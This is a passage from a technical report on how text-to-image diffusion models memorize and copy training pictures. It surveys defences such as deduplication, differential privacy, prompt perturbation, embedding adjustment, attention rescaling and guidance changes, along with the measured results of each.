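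To see whether the method prevented copying, the developers trained two small models with the architecture of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They removed only exact duplicates from the first model's training data, but from the second's they also removed every near-duplicate with an SSCD score above 0.5. They ran Nasr and colleagues' attack on both models, and the second produced a fifth as many suspected copies as the first.

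This is better evidence for deduplication than any comparison between released versions of Stable Diffusion, because the two models differed only in their data. But the developers counted groups of matching images without checking each one against the training data. They also tested only the small models, not Stable Diffusion 3 itself, for which they chose four different thresholds.

Results for the released models point the same way. *You Don't Need All That Attention* reports that 215 of Webster's 500 prompts scored above 0.7 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 96 did on version 2.0. On Stable Diffusion 3, it found only 39 prompts above 0.3, and *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* found 32. These prompts averaged 0.34, well above the 0.07 that *You Don't Need All That Attention* measured for ordinary training captions on the two older models. Some of these images may share a layout with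 the training picture, or the caption may simply describe it closely.

Deduplication does not explain all of this fall. Webster chose the prompts for the first version of Stable Diffusion, and version 3 also has a different kind of network and three text encoders instead of one. If the end markers in CLIP's embedding are part of the cause, as Kim and No argue, changing the encoders could reduce copying by itself.

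### What developers did in 2026

Reports from 2026 on the image models *HiDream-O1-Image*, *Nucleus-Image* and *Mage-Flow*, and on the datasets MONET and *GPIC*, describe deduplication as a routine part of preparing data. *GPIC* is a collection of pictures whose licences permit reuse. The table shows how four of these projects searched for duplicates and how much they removed.

| Model or dataset | Method | Share removed |
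|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1-Image | SSCD search within 16,000 clusters | About 20% |
| Nucleus-Image | Identical files, then a perceptual hash | 3–5%, then about 8% more |
| MONET | Web addresses and a perceptual hash, then SSCD of 0.75 or more | 8% |
| GPIC | SSCD above 0.9625, and groups of five or more linked pictures | About 8% |

Only some deduplication is meant to prevent copying. HiDream-O1-Image's developers deduplicated their data to train more efficiently and to reduce the risk of memorization. Nucleus-Image's developers did so to increase variety in the data and reduce overfitting late in training. Mage-Flow's developers combined deduplication with filters for quality and safety, leaving about 1.3 billion pictures and captions.

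The thresholds matter at least as much as the method. MONET's developers looked at pairs on either side of a similarity score of 0.75. Above it they consistently found crops, flips, colour changes and added watermarks. Below it they found related but distinct pictures, such as different frames of one series, which they kept for variety. This boundary seems sensible for ordinary copies but is less useful against templates, since two pictures that share only a layout can easily score below it.

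GPIC's developers were even more cautious about removing pictures, because those with a suitable licence are expensive to collect. When two pictures had a similarity score above 0.9625, they removed the one with the lower resolution. They also looked for chains of similar pictures and kept only the highest-resolution picture from any chain of five or more. The second rule would reduce a long enough series of clocks to a single picture, which the one-by-one search for Stable Diffusion 3 might not. But pairs and small groups with scores of, for example, 0.9 remain in the data.

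Mage-Flow also trains on several captions of different lengths for each picture, to teach the model to follow both short and long prompts. This could increase or reduce copying, because Somepalli and colleagues found that varied captions reduced it and specific captions increased it.

These percentages don't measure copying, because a developer who removes 20% of a very repetitive collection may leave more duplicates behind than one who removes 8% of a clean one. Measuring copying requires attacking the finished model, as Stability AI did with its small test models.

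### Dropping pictures during training

Deduplication assumes that repeated pictures are the ones a model is likely to memorize. Another approach is to watch the model during training and drop any picture it seems to be memorizing. In 2024, Yuxin Wen and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, and Jie Ren and colleagues proposed another.

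Wen and colleagues' signal is D, the difference between the noise predicted with and without the caption, which Hong and colleagues also used in their search for prompts. The training program computes D for each picture in a batch and leaves any picture whose D exceeds a chosen threshold out of that weight update. This takes one extra run of the network per picture. Ren and colleagues instead use cross-attention, which concentrates on a few places in the text embedding when the prompt is memorized.

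The method's success depends on how reliably these signals identify memorized pictures. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* tested both signals on finished models, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. Wen and colleagues' signal caught 34% of the known memorized prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 21% on version 2.0. Ren and colleagues' signal caught 43% and 11%. These figures are probably too low, because some of the listed prompts do not really make the models copy training pictures. During training, a picture missed on one pass may also be caught on a later one.

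But with a false alarm rate of 1%, each pass over a dataset of 1.3 billion pictures would leave out 13 million harmless ones. They would not be a random selection, because a caption that describes something unusual can also produce a large D. *You Don't Need All That Attention* warns that such methods may suppress rare subjects for this reason. The signal also does not rise until the model has started to memorize a picture, so before training a developer can only guess which pictures those will be.

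Kothandaraman and Pytlarz (2025) object in *Beyond Memorization* that dropping whole pictures also discards the harmless things a model could learn from them. They want the model to learn some features of a picture and not others. In their example, a developer might want a model to learn from pictures of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, what a panda doing kung fu looks like, but not Po's shorts and markings.

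The training program computes two gradients for the picture. A gradient is the list of changes to the weights that would most quickly reduce the loss. The first, g, comes from a general caption such as "a panda doing Kung Fu". The second, f, comes from a caption that describes only the protected features. The program then subtracts from g the part that points in the same direction as f:

g′ = g − (⟨g, f⟩ / ‖f‖²) · f

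Here ⟨g, f⟩ measures how much the two gradients agree. Because g′ is at right angles to f, a very small step along it does not make the model better at drawing the protected features. In the paper's example, ordinary fine-tuning on one picture of Po made the model reproduce the character, while fine-tuning with g′ produced a generic kung fu panda.

The mathematical guarantee covers only one small step at a time, whereas real training takes many steps of finite size. It also depends on the second caption naming everything the developer wants to protect, which is feasible for a few famous characters but not for millions of photographs whose owners nobody has asked.

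### Training only on licensed pictures

A developer can also limit the training data to pictures whose licences permit reuse, as GPIC does. The model can still memorize these pictures, but a copy is less likely to infringe anyone's rights.

A model may still copy training images even when copying is less likely. The portrait of Ann Graham Lotz that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse the picture if they credit the author, link to the licence and note any changes. Stable Diffusion reproduced it without doing any of this. Licences also come from the copyright owner, usually the photographer, and do not show that the person in the picture agreed to anything, so a licensed photograph of a private person raises the same privacy problem as an unlicensed one.

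Licensed collections are also smaller. After deduplication GPIC had 101.3 million pictures, about a thirteenth of the 1.3 billion that Mage-Flow kept. Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying began after a number of training steps proportional to the size of the dataset. If the same held at this scale, a model trained on GPIC would start to copy after about a thirteenth as many steps as one trained on Mage-Flow's pictures. Their experiments used small greyscale portraits, so the exact ratio may not carry over. But a developer who moves to a smaller licensed dataset and trains for just as many steps should expect more memorization, and cannot rely on the licences to prevent it.

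### Differentially private training

Every method so far tries to find the risky pictures. Differential privacy instead limits the influence of every picture, so that nobody needs to know which ones are at risk. Suppose that D and D′ are two datasets that differ in a single picture. A training method is differentially private if, for any set A of possible finished models,

P(A given D) ≤ e^ε · P(A given D′) + δ

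where δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With a small ε, the finished model would have been almost equally likely without the picture, so it can reveal very little about it. At ε = 1, no outcome can become more than about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. This is a mathematical guarantee, and it holds against an attacker who has the weights.

The usual way to achieve it is to change how the program updates the weights. For each picture i in a batch, the program computes the gradient gᵢ separately, shrinks it if its length exceeds a limit C, adds up the results and then adds random noise:

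update = Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖ / C) + noise

Shrinking the gradients limits how far each picture can move the weights, and the noise hides what remains of its contribution. Both also make it harder for the model to learn. A larger ε allows less noise and gives a weaker guarantee.

When Nasr and colleagues tried differentially private training on CIFAR-10, it failed every time, even with ε at about 50, where the factor e^ε is roughly 5 × 10²¹ and the guarantee means almost nothing. Either shrinking the gradients or adding the noise was enough to make training fail. They mention other work that had trained small diffusion models privately without much loss of quality, so the failure may partly reflect their own implementation. But they concluded that training private image generators would probably need new methods. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz likewise say that useful guarantees often require enough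 noise to harm the model considerably.

The guarantee also covers one picture at a time. If a dataset contains k copies of a picture, removing them all makes k changes to the data, and the factor grows from e^ε to e^(kε). At ε = 1, the guarantee gives a picture with 100 copies practically no protection. Differential privacy therefore still requires deduplication, and the pictures that Stable Diffusion copied most were duplicates.

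### Why exclusion survives publication

Anyone who downloads a model can delete the code around it, but removing data affects the weights themselves. If a developer leaves a picture out altogether, training never adjusts the weights to reproduce it, so an attacker has nothing to recover. *You Don't Need All That Attention* argues more generally that when training-time methods succeed, the model resists even attackers with white-box access.

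An attacker could still search for an adversarial embedding that makes the model generate something like the missing picture. But the search needs the picture as its target, so the information would come from the attacker. Anyone can also fine-tune open weights on the missing picture to get a model that copies it, but that would be a new model, and whoever trained it would have caused the copying.

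Unlike full exclusion, deduplication keeps one picture from each group of duplicates, and the model still trains on it. This makes a copy much less likely but does not rule it out, as the CIFAR-10 and Imagen results show. Even if the model cannot reproduce the picture, the weights may reveal that it was in the training data. Removing duplicates is therefore not enough for a person who wants a photograph taken out of a training set.

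Kothandaraman and Pytlarz offer a formal argument for why pictures that stay in the data remain a risk. Let α be the share of the training data made up of some set of pictures, and let δ now stand for the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the data give to any set of images. The model must then produce an image from that set with a probability of at least α − δ. Over N attempts, the chance of at least one such image is at least

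1 − (1 − α + δ)^N

which approaches 1 as N grows, provided that α is larger than δ. That condition is hard to meet. A picture with 100 copies among 160 million has an α of less than one in a million, and no real image generator matches its training data anywhere near that closely. For single pictures the formula therefore gives no useful bound. It fits broad subjects better, such as a celebrity who appears in a large share of the data, and only if the model is extremely accurate.

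All these methods work only before or during training, which is their main weakness. A developer who discovers a copied picture afterwards has to remove it from the training data and train again, and according to Nasr and colleagues, training a large diffusion model costs millions of dollars. The operator of a hosted model can at least replace the old version, but with open weights the old version stays on the computers of everyone who downloaded it. Stability AI removed duplicates before it trained Stable Diffusion 2, but that did not change the copies of version 1.4 that people had already downloaded.

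The same limit applies to the many developers who now build on other people's models, because they have no control over the original training data. OpenJourney and Realistic Vision inherited the memorized pictures of Stable Diffusion 1, and their developers could not have prevented this, however careful they were with the pictures they added.

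## Changing the prompt: random tokens and adjusted embeddings

A memorized picture usually appears only when the prompt is close to its caption, so developers who cannot retrain a model can try changing the prompt instead. Researchers now routinely compare new methods with two such defences, neither of which changes the weights. One adds random words to the prompt, and the other adjusts the text embedding until the prompt has less influence on the image.

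### Adding random words

Somepalli and colleagues thought of a specific caption as a key that retrieves one picture, so they tested four ways to alter that key during generation: adding a little random noise to the text embedding, inserting random words, inserting random numbers up to a million, and repeating words already in the prompt. For the last three, the program attempts the change four times per prompt.

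In one example, "Wall View 003" became "Wall disappointment View part senator 003 historian". The prompt for the Ann Graham Lotz portrait became "Living in polaris the Light atrix with Ann Graham ancy Lotz turban". Some additions are word fragments because the text encoder's vocabulary includes pieces of words.

To measure the effect, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 LAION pictures, some of them repeated together with their captions, and generated 4,000 images. The top 5% of images had SSCD scores above 0.66 without a defence, 0.64 with noise on the embedding, 0.60 with repeated words, 0.57 with random numbers and 0.56 with random words. They count an image as a partial copy if it scores above 0.5, so with each of these defences at least one image in twenty was still a partial copy by their standard. Training the model with about twenty different captions for each picture worked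 better, lowering the top-5% threshold to 0.47, but someone who already has a finished model can't use that defence.

### A signal for memorized prompts

Random words also spoil prompts that were never going to produce a copy. Wen and colleagues wanted to find the risky prompts first. Their signal is D, the same gap between the noise predicted with and without the prompt that they used to drop pictures during training. At step t it is

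Dₜ = ‖N(xₜ, t, y) − N(xₜ, t, ∅)‖

and the detector averages it over the steps it has seen. If the average exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the prompt. Classifier-free guidance already needs both predictions, so computing Dₜ costs almost nothing.

The formula for the estimated picture explains why the signal works. Subtracting the estimate without the prompt from the estimate with it gives

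‖x̂(y) − x̂(∅)‖ = √((1 − aₜ) / aₜ) · Dₜ

so at any given step, Dₜ measures how far the prompt moves the estimate. The signal is therefore strong from the start for a memorized prompt, whose first estimate is already close to the training picture, as Kim and colleagues showed.

Wen and colleagues tested the detector on Webster's 500 prompts and 2,000 others, including captions, prompts written by users and random strings. They compared it with the older approach of generating many images and checking whether the images resemble one another. The table gives the AUC (the probability that a random memorized prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one) and the share of memorized prompts caught when the threshold wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones.

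| Method | Images per prompt | Steps used | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dₜ | 1 | First | 0.960 | 76% | 0.2 |
| Dₜ | 4 | First | 0.990 | 91% | 0.8 |
| Dₜ | 1 | First 10 | 0.989 | 94% | 1.9 |
| Dₜ | 4 | First 10 | 0.998 | 98% | 7.5 |
| Similarity between images (SSCD) | 16 | All 50 | 0.934 | 52% | 39.6 |

An operator could therefore stop a suspicious generation after the first of 50 steps. Template prompts tend to give a weaker signal than verbatim ones, because the model has memorized only part of the picture.

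Later tests of the first-step signal gave worse results. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, measured an AUC of 0.902. A threshold that flagged 1% of their ordinary prompts caught 52% of the memorized ones, and one that flagged 5% caught 58%. The 5% threshold still caught only about 55% of the prompts whose images scored above 0.5, so prompts on the memorized list that produce no copies do not explain the low detection rates. The choice of ordinary prompts may explain part of the gap between the studies, because it determines the threshold.

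False alarms matter too, because memorized prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is memorized and a service receives 100,000 prompts, then at the rates in the first row of the table, the detector would catch 76 of the 100 memorized prompts and flag 999 ordinary ones, about 13 false alarms for every real case. Refusing all of these prompts would annoy many users, and changing them slightly does less harm. When Joo and colleagues applied their own defence only to flagged prompts, the average quality score for ordinary prompts barely changed, although it fell noticeably for the 5% that were flagged.

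The operator must set the threshold by measuring Dₜ on prompts known to be harmless, and a score above it does not show how likely memorization is. Wen and colleagues hoped that later work would provide statistical confidence levels. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses a related problem with a method that monitors each image as it forms and guarantees a limit on the false alarm rate, despite checking the image many times.

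Asthana and Belagiannis argue in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) that the size of the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt detects memorization well only while the image is still very noisy. At that stage, the probability the model assigns to an image falls off at about the same rate in every direction, so the size captures how sharply the probability peaks around one picture. At low noise, the probability falls off much faster in some directions than in others, and the size no longer captures the sharpness of the peak. They found that for memorized prompts, the difference at low noise points in much the same direction as the prediction without a prompt. Their detector adds a measure of this alignment to the size. It needs no denoising, because it runs the network on pure noise, once with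 the noise level set to high and once with it set to low.

### Adjusting the embedding

Once the detector flags a prompt, the program can reduce the signal directly. Write e for the prompt's text embedding and x for the starting noise. Wen and colleagues minimize

L(e) = ‖N(x, e) − N(x, ∅)‖

at the first step only, as follows:

1. Turn the prompt into the embedding e and draw the starting noise x.
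2. Run the network with e and with the empty prompt, and compute L(e).
3. If L(e) is at or below a chosen target, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the gradient of L with respect to e, which shows how to change each number in the embedding to reduce L fastest, and take a small step that way.
5. Return to step 2, but take no more than ten steps in total.
6. Generate the image as usual from the adjusted embedding.

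Wen and colleagues adjust the embedding with Adam, a standard optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.05. Working on the first step is enough because reducing the difference there also reduces it at later steps. Stopping at a target value keeps the embedding close to its original meaning, and they tried targets from 1 to 5.

The same gradient can show which words are responsible for the copying. If a word's vector has a large gradient, changing that word would greatly affect L. For the prompt "A painting of the Great Wave off Kanagawa by Katsushika Hokusai", changing the two words with the largest gradients greatly reduced the copying, while extensive changes to the other words did not. Some trigger words are symbols or look trivial, so a person would have trouble guessing them. An operator could use the gradients to suggest which words a user should change.

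Computing gradients takes memory as well as time, because the program must store the network's intermediate results. Wen and colleagues report up to 6 seconds per generation on their hardware. *Finding NeMo* points out that the program must repeat the work for every seed and prompt, and that memory use grows with the number of images generated at once. An operator can limit this overhead by adjusting only flagged prompts, but then the defence does nothing for memorized prompts that the detector misses.

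The defence reduces the quantity that the detector measures, so a low L after adjustment cannot show that it worked; that requires comparing the finished images.

### Copying against following the prompt

*Finding NeMo* tested both defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows median SSCD scores and prompt alignment, the CLIP similarity between the image and the prompt. For template prompts, the SSCD score against the training image is only 0.04 without any defence, which is too low to show whether a defence helps. The table instead shows the similarity to the image that the undefended model generates from the same seed.

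| Defence | Verbatim: similarity to training picture | Verbatim: similarity between seeds | Verbatim: prompt alignment | Template: similarity to undefended image | Template: prompt alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 1 random token | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 4 random tokens | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 10 random tokens | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
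| Adjusted embedding | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

One random token is too few. The median of 0.59 has a typical deviation of 0.31, so some verbatim prompts still give almost perfect copies. Four tokens stop most verbatim copying, and ten stop nearly all of it but reduce alignment from 0.32 to 0.28. The adjusted embedding reduces copying about as much as ten tokens but loses half as much alignment.

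The template figures are harder to interpret. Adding one random token lowers the similarity to the undefended image from 1.00 to 0.16, but two undefended images generated from different seeds already have a similarity of only 0.17, even though the model may have copied the same layout into both. The added token may therefore have changed the image no more than a new seed would. Ten tokens and the adjusted embedding lower the similarity further, to 0.08, but we can't tell from these scores whether the layout has gone.

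A drop of 0.04 in alignment is substantial. In tests by Kim and No, images from memorized prompts scored about 0.32. After they blanked out much of the embedding, the resulting images, which they described as collapsed, still scored 0.29. Copies also have an advantage in alignment scores, because a copied picture naturally matches its own caption.

Both defences make images match the prompt less well because the words that trigger copying also determine what the model draws. With random tokens, the model may draw the extra words. Adjusting the embedding lowers L(e), which is zero when the prediction with the prompt equals the prediction without it. At that point the guided prediction is N(xₜ, t, ∅) at any guidance strength, and the image does not depend on the prompt. The target loss sets how close the adjustment gets to that point.

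Joo and colleagues measured this trade-off at several settings, using all 500 of Webster's prompts. Their second quality measure, ImageReward, is a network trained to predict which images people prefer, and a higher score is better.

| Setting | Similarity to training picture | Prompt alignment | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.54 | 0.301 | −0.01 |
| 1 random token | 0.48 | 0.290 | −0.10 |
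| 2 random tokens | 0.42 | 0.278 | −0.16 |
| 4 random tokens | 0.34 | 0.261 | −0.35 |
| 6 random tokens | 0.27 | 0.241 | −0.55 |
| Adjusted embedding, target 6 | 0.31 | 0.273 | −0.25 |
| Adjusted embedding, target 5 | 0.25 | 0.264 | −0.33 |
| Adjusted embedding, target 4 | 0.20 | 0.255 | −0.44 |
| Adjusted embedding, target 3 | 0.13 | 0.237 | −0.65 |

At about the same alignment, adding six random tokens to the prompt leaves a similarity of 0.27, while adjusting the embedding with a target of 3 leaves 0.13. The adjusted embedding is therefore the better defence in this test, but no setting removes the copying without reducing alignment.

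Kim and No obtained much worse results for both defences. On 458 carefully checked verbatim prompts, the average similarity was 0.58 with random tokens and 0.51 with adjusted embeddings. On Webster's full list, the averages were 0.70 and 0.65. Kim and No compared each image with the image generated without the defence instead of the training picture, but this cannot explain the whole difference, because *Finding NeMo* made the same comparison for verbatim prompts and measured 0.08 for adjusted embeddings.

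The running times suggest one possible reason. In Kim and No's tests, an ordinary image took about 3.2 seconds to generate and one from an adjusted embedding took about 3.6. The extra time, roughly 0.4 seconds, allows only a few gradient steps, so the program may have reached its target early and left many embeddings almost unchanged. They used the same target of 3 that worked well for Joo and colleagues, so the two programs may also measure the loss on different scales.

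Settings do not carry over between models. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, Joo and colleagues had to use targets between 40 and 70. Random tokens also did little on that model. Four tokens reduced average similarity only from 0.29 to 0.27, and eight reduced it to 0.20 but also lowered alignment from 0.26 to 0.22.

### The padding after the prompt

Both defences change the embedding without regard to which of its vectors cause the copying. Kim and No attribute the copying to the padding, the repeated end markers that follow a short prompt. They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by blanking out or replacing some of the vectors for a memorized prompt, then comparing the new image with the one generated before the change. An SSCD similarity score near 1 means that the change made almost no difference.

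- When they blanked out the prompt's own words, the score was 0.42.
- When they blanked out the first end marker, the score was 0.95.
- When they blanked out the padding, the score fell to 0.07.
- When they kept only the padding and filled the other places with its average, the score was 0.50.

In another test they swapped vectors between two prompts. Swapping only the first end marker had no visible effect, but swapping the padding too produced the other prompt's image.

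Kim and No trace this to the way CLIP was trained. Its text encoder processes the prompt from left to right, so the vector at the end marker can reflect the whole prompt, and CLIP's training directly optimizes only that vector. The padding then repeats this summary many times. The vectors of individual words hardly matter, but adding a random word can still prevent a copied image because it changes the summary and every repetition of it.

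Their fix fills the empty places with exclamation marks instead of end markers. On the 458 verbatim prompts, this reduced the average similarity to the undefended image to 0.14. Blanking out the remaining end marker as well reduced it to 0.08. They also tried keeping the usual padding but blanking out 70% of it, which gave 0.10. Blanking out all of it often ruined the image.

The fix needs no detector or gradients, so it adds almost no time. An operator can apply it to every prompt because it did little harm to ordinary ones. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, alignment fell from 0.35 to 0.34 and a visual quality score fell from 5.47 to 5.42, both well within the normal variation between images.

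It worked less well on Webster's full list, where similarity was 0.39 and alignment 0.29, perhaps because most of those prompts produce template copies. An attention-based defence from Ren and colleagues reduced similarity to 0.20 on the same list, but alignment fell to 0.26. Joo and colleagues, who also work on attention, found that the first end marker carries useful information. When they removed it, a prompt for a baby produced an image of a group of people. Weakening it along with the padding reduced copying a little further but made the images worse.

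The fix has little to offer Stable Diffusion 2.1, which already pads its prompts with exclamation marks and still produces template copies.

### Prompt rewriting in hosted products

Companies that host image generators can have a language model rewrite prompts instead of adding random words to them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an early example, in which ChatGPT turned a user's request into the prompt for the image model DALL·E 3. ChatGPT added detail to vague requests, removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. A prompt about Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach became one about "a political leader", and LeBron James became "a professional basketball player".

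OpenAI tested its safeguards with 500 artificial prompts that asked for public figures. An early version of the system showed a public figure in 2.5% of the images, and the released version in none. The company then tried 500 prompts from early users that had been likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% still produced one, ChatGPT refused 33.8%, and the image component refused 29%. Rewriting prompts was one of several changes, along with refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a filter on finished images, so the tests do not show how much it contributed.

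They also measured likenesses of famous people, whereas copying concerns particular pictures. Rewriting probably reduces copying too, because the model no longer receives the original caption, but OpenAI did not publish a test of this. Unlike random words, a rewritten prompt can stay close to what the user wanted. However, a generic description can still lead to a specific image. The early version sometimes drew real people when given phrases such as "a famous pop-star", and testers could get public figures with keywords that hinted at them without naming them. OpenAI also wrote that it could not anticipate every combination of words that might cause a copyright problem.

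Banning words is an even weaker defence. According to Wen and colleagues, Midjourney blocked prompts containing "Afghan" to stop its model from producing images like the famous photograph of the Afghan girl, but other prompts could still produce them.

OpenAI found that rewriting a prompt could change the meaning of the request. In one case, the system put a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman into a scene of tiny potato kings, because it had been adding descriptions of people to make its images more diverse.

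### Who has to run the defence

The operator of a hosted model can apply these defences to every request, but users can repeat a request. The program draws new random words each time, so a weak setting may let a copy through after several attempts. An adjusted embedding also depends on the starting noise, which changes with the seed. The exclamation-mark padding is the same every time, so repeating a request doesn't weaken it, although another prompt might produce the copy.

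Somepalli and colleagues suggested letting users add random words to the prompt when they wanted a less derivative image. That would help an illustrator who wants to avoid copying someone's work by accident, but with open weights, a person who wants the memorized picture can leave the random words out.

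## Changing attention and guidance while the image forms

A developer can also change the calculations that turn noise into an image, without changing the prompt or its embedding. Some methods change how much weight cross-attention gives to each part of the prompt. Others change how strongly guidance steers the image towards the prompt.

### Rescaling attention

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, measured how Stable Diffusion 1.4 distributes attention weight across the text vectors. With ordinary prompts, more than 80% of the weight goes to the marker that begins every prompt. That marker's vector contains no information about the words that follow, and the rest of the weight is enough to convey the prompt's meaning. With memorized prompts, much more of the weight goes to a few other vectors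 and stays there throughout denoising.

The tokens that matter most depend on the kind of copy. Prompts that reproduce the picture paired with their own caption rely more on the end markers, whose summary of the prompt can single out one caption. Template prompts rely more on the words their captions share.

Ren and colleagues turned this into a detector based on entropy, which measures how widely the attention is spread. Using one layer at the first denoising step, it caught 98% of Webster's prompts while wrongly flagging 3% of ordinary prompts, all written by GPT-4. In a later comparison with ordinary prompts from several sources, which Asthana and Belagiannis reproduce, a detector based on the same idea caught only 12% at a false alarm rate of 1%.

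The defence makes two changes before the softmax. It sets the scores of all the end markers to minus infinity, so they receive no weight, and it multiplies the score of the beginning marker by a factor C. Suppose the beginning marker and a trigger word both score 4 and another word scores 2. The softmax gives them weights of 47%, 47% and 6%. With C = 1.25, the marker's score rises to 5 and the weights become about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. The trigger word loses almost half its weight but still gets about seven times as much as the other word. Multiplying the marker's score therefore weakens the whole prompt, not just the trigger.

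With C between 1.1 and 1.25, the average similarity to the training picture fell from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3. Either change alone left some copies. Raising C to 2 also stopped the copying, but some images no longer looked like the celebrities named in the prompt. Ren and colleagues measured no loss of speed, but two later studies did, perhaps because the programs differed. An image took 2.9 seconds instead of 1.7 in *Broken Memories*, and 15.3 seconds instead of 7.6 in *You Don't Need All That Attention*.

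Joo and colleagues spread the attention out instead of moving it to the beginning marker. In the first 5 of 50 steps, their method blurs the weights across neighbouring places in the prompt, so that attention concentrated on one word is shared among several. Throughout denoising, it also doubles the weight on the prompt's own words and cuts the weight on the padding to a tenth. With a narrow blur, a word keeps about 40% of its original weight, or 80% after the doubling, while its neighbours gain, so the prompt as a whole has more influence but the trigger has less. With a wider blur, the average similarity on Webster's 500 prompts was 0.23 and prompt alignment was 0.273. A rival method that searches for better starting noise reached the same similarity with an alignment of 0.265.

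*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* narrows the target further, to individual attention heads. Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. The researchers scored each head by how much its attention weights changed when they removed the prompt. For memorized prompts, a few heads in the first four layers scored far higher than the rest. Weakening the three highest-scoring heads in a layer greatly reduced copying, while weakening the three lowest had almost no effect. The defence identifies the high-scoring heads at the first step and removes part of what the prompt adds to those heads' output.

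### Delaying, reversing and adding guidance

Turning down classifier-free guidance only partly reduces copying. At a guidance strength of 1, the model uses only its ordinary prediction with the prompt, which is enough to lead many memorized prompts back to the training image. In one test in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, images generated at this strength with no other defence still had an average similarity of 0.57 to the training images.

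Jain and colleagues (2025) instead change when guidance starts. They describe an "attraction basin", a region of noisy images from which guidance leads to the memorized picture. Their program generates the first steps without guidance, setting g = 0 in the guidance formula, so the image develops as if there were no prompt. Asthana and Belagiannis explain that this works because, by the time guidance starts, the image has moved far enough that the nearest picture matching the prompt is no longer the memorized one. Another version makes g negative at first, which pushes the image away from the prompt. It uses Wen and colleagues' signal, the gap between the two guesses, to decide when to switch back.

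The early steps settle the image's layout, but with this method the prompt either has no effect during those steps or steers the image away from what it describes. In tests reported in *Broken Memories*, images made this way often strayed too far from the prompt, and each took 3.4 seconds to generate instead of 1.7.

*Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models* (2024), by Chen Chen, Daochang Liu and Chang Xu, keeps the guidance and adds a method called Anti-Memorization Guidance. The method monitors the image as it forms and, only when it comes too close to a known training picture, adds up to three correction terms to the predicted noise. According to Joo and colleagues, the terms address duplicated pictures, duplicated captions and overly specific prompts. The operator can set the strength of the correction and choose a similarity measure suited to detecting either pixel-level copies or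 copied objects. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) applies the same approach to sound by comparing each generated track with its nearest neighbour in the training set.

Comparing the output with real training images is more direct than looking for signs of memorization inside the network, but it requires the training data. If that data was collected from the web, each check means searching a very large number of pictures. Most people who run Stable Diffusion have no copy of LAION, so they could not use the method as designed.

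### GUARD

GUARD, the method introduced in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, combines weakened attention with a change to the guidance. The name stands for "Guidance Using Attractive-Repulsive Dynamics". At each step the network makes three guesses: one without the prompt, one with it, and one with the prompt but with less attention on suspicious places. Writing N⁺ for the last of these,

guided guess = N(xₜ, t, ∅) + s · [N⁺ − N(xₜ, t, ∅)] − r · [N(xₜ, t, y) − N(xₜ, t, ∅)]

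The term with s pulls the image towards what the network would produce with the weakened attention. The term with r pushes it away from what the network would normally produce, which for a memorized prompt is the training picture. Using only the r term can ruin the image, because it doesn't specify what to produce instead. The target N⁺ is only a noise prediction, so the operator needs neither training data nor a substitute picture.

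To find suspicious text vectors, the program takes the highest attention weight each one receives anywhere in the image and calculates how many standard deviations this lies above the average for the prompt. If the result exceeds a threshold, the program multiplies that vector's scores by a number between 0 and 1 before the softmax. It repeats the search at every step.

GUARD searches each prompt separately for attention spikes because the researchers found no fixed pattern. With verbatim prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 pays a lot of attention to the end marker, but often even more to certain words. With template prompts, version 2.0 pays less attention to the end marker in the early steps than it does with ordinary prompts, so a method that always suppresses this marker misses the cause. The paper gives three standard deviations as an example threshold, but for verbatim prompts the researchers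 tried thresholds of only 0.1 to 0.3. These flag many places with only slightly more attention than average, so the method is less selective than a search for spikes sounds.

The comparison used only prompts whose undefended images scored above 0.7: 72 verbatim and 143 template prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 96 template prompts for version 2.0. For Stable Diffusion 3, the threshold was 0.3, which left 39 prompts. Each method was tuned separately for each group, using the setting that gave the least copying while lowering alignment by no more than 15%. The table shows the average SSCD score, and the time per image on version 1.4.

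| Defence | 1.4, verbatim | 1.4, template | 2.0, template | 3 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 7.6 |
| Random tokens | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 7.6 |
| Adjusted embedding | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 9.2 |
| Ren and colleagues' rescaling | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.36 | not applicable | 15.3 |
| Adjusted starting noise | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 12.1 |
| Weakened attention without the push | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 7.8 |
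| GUARD | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 11.0 |

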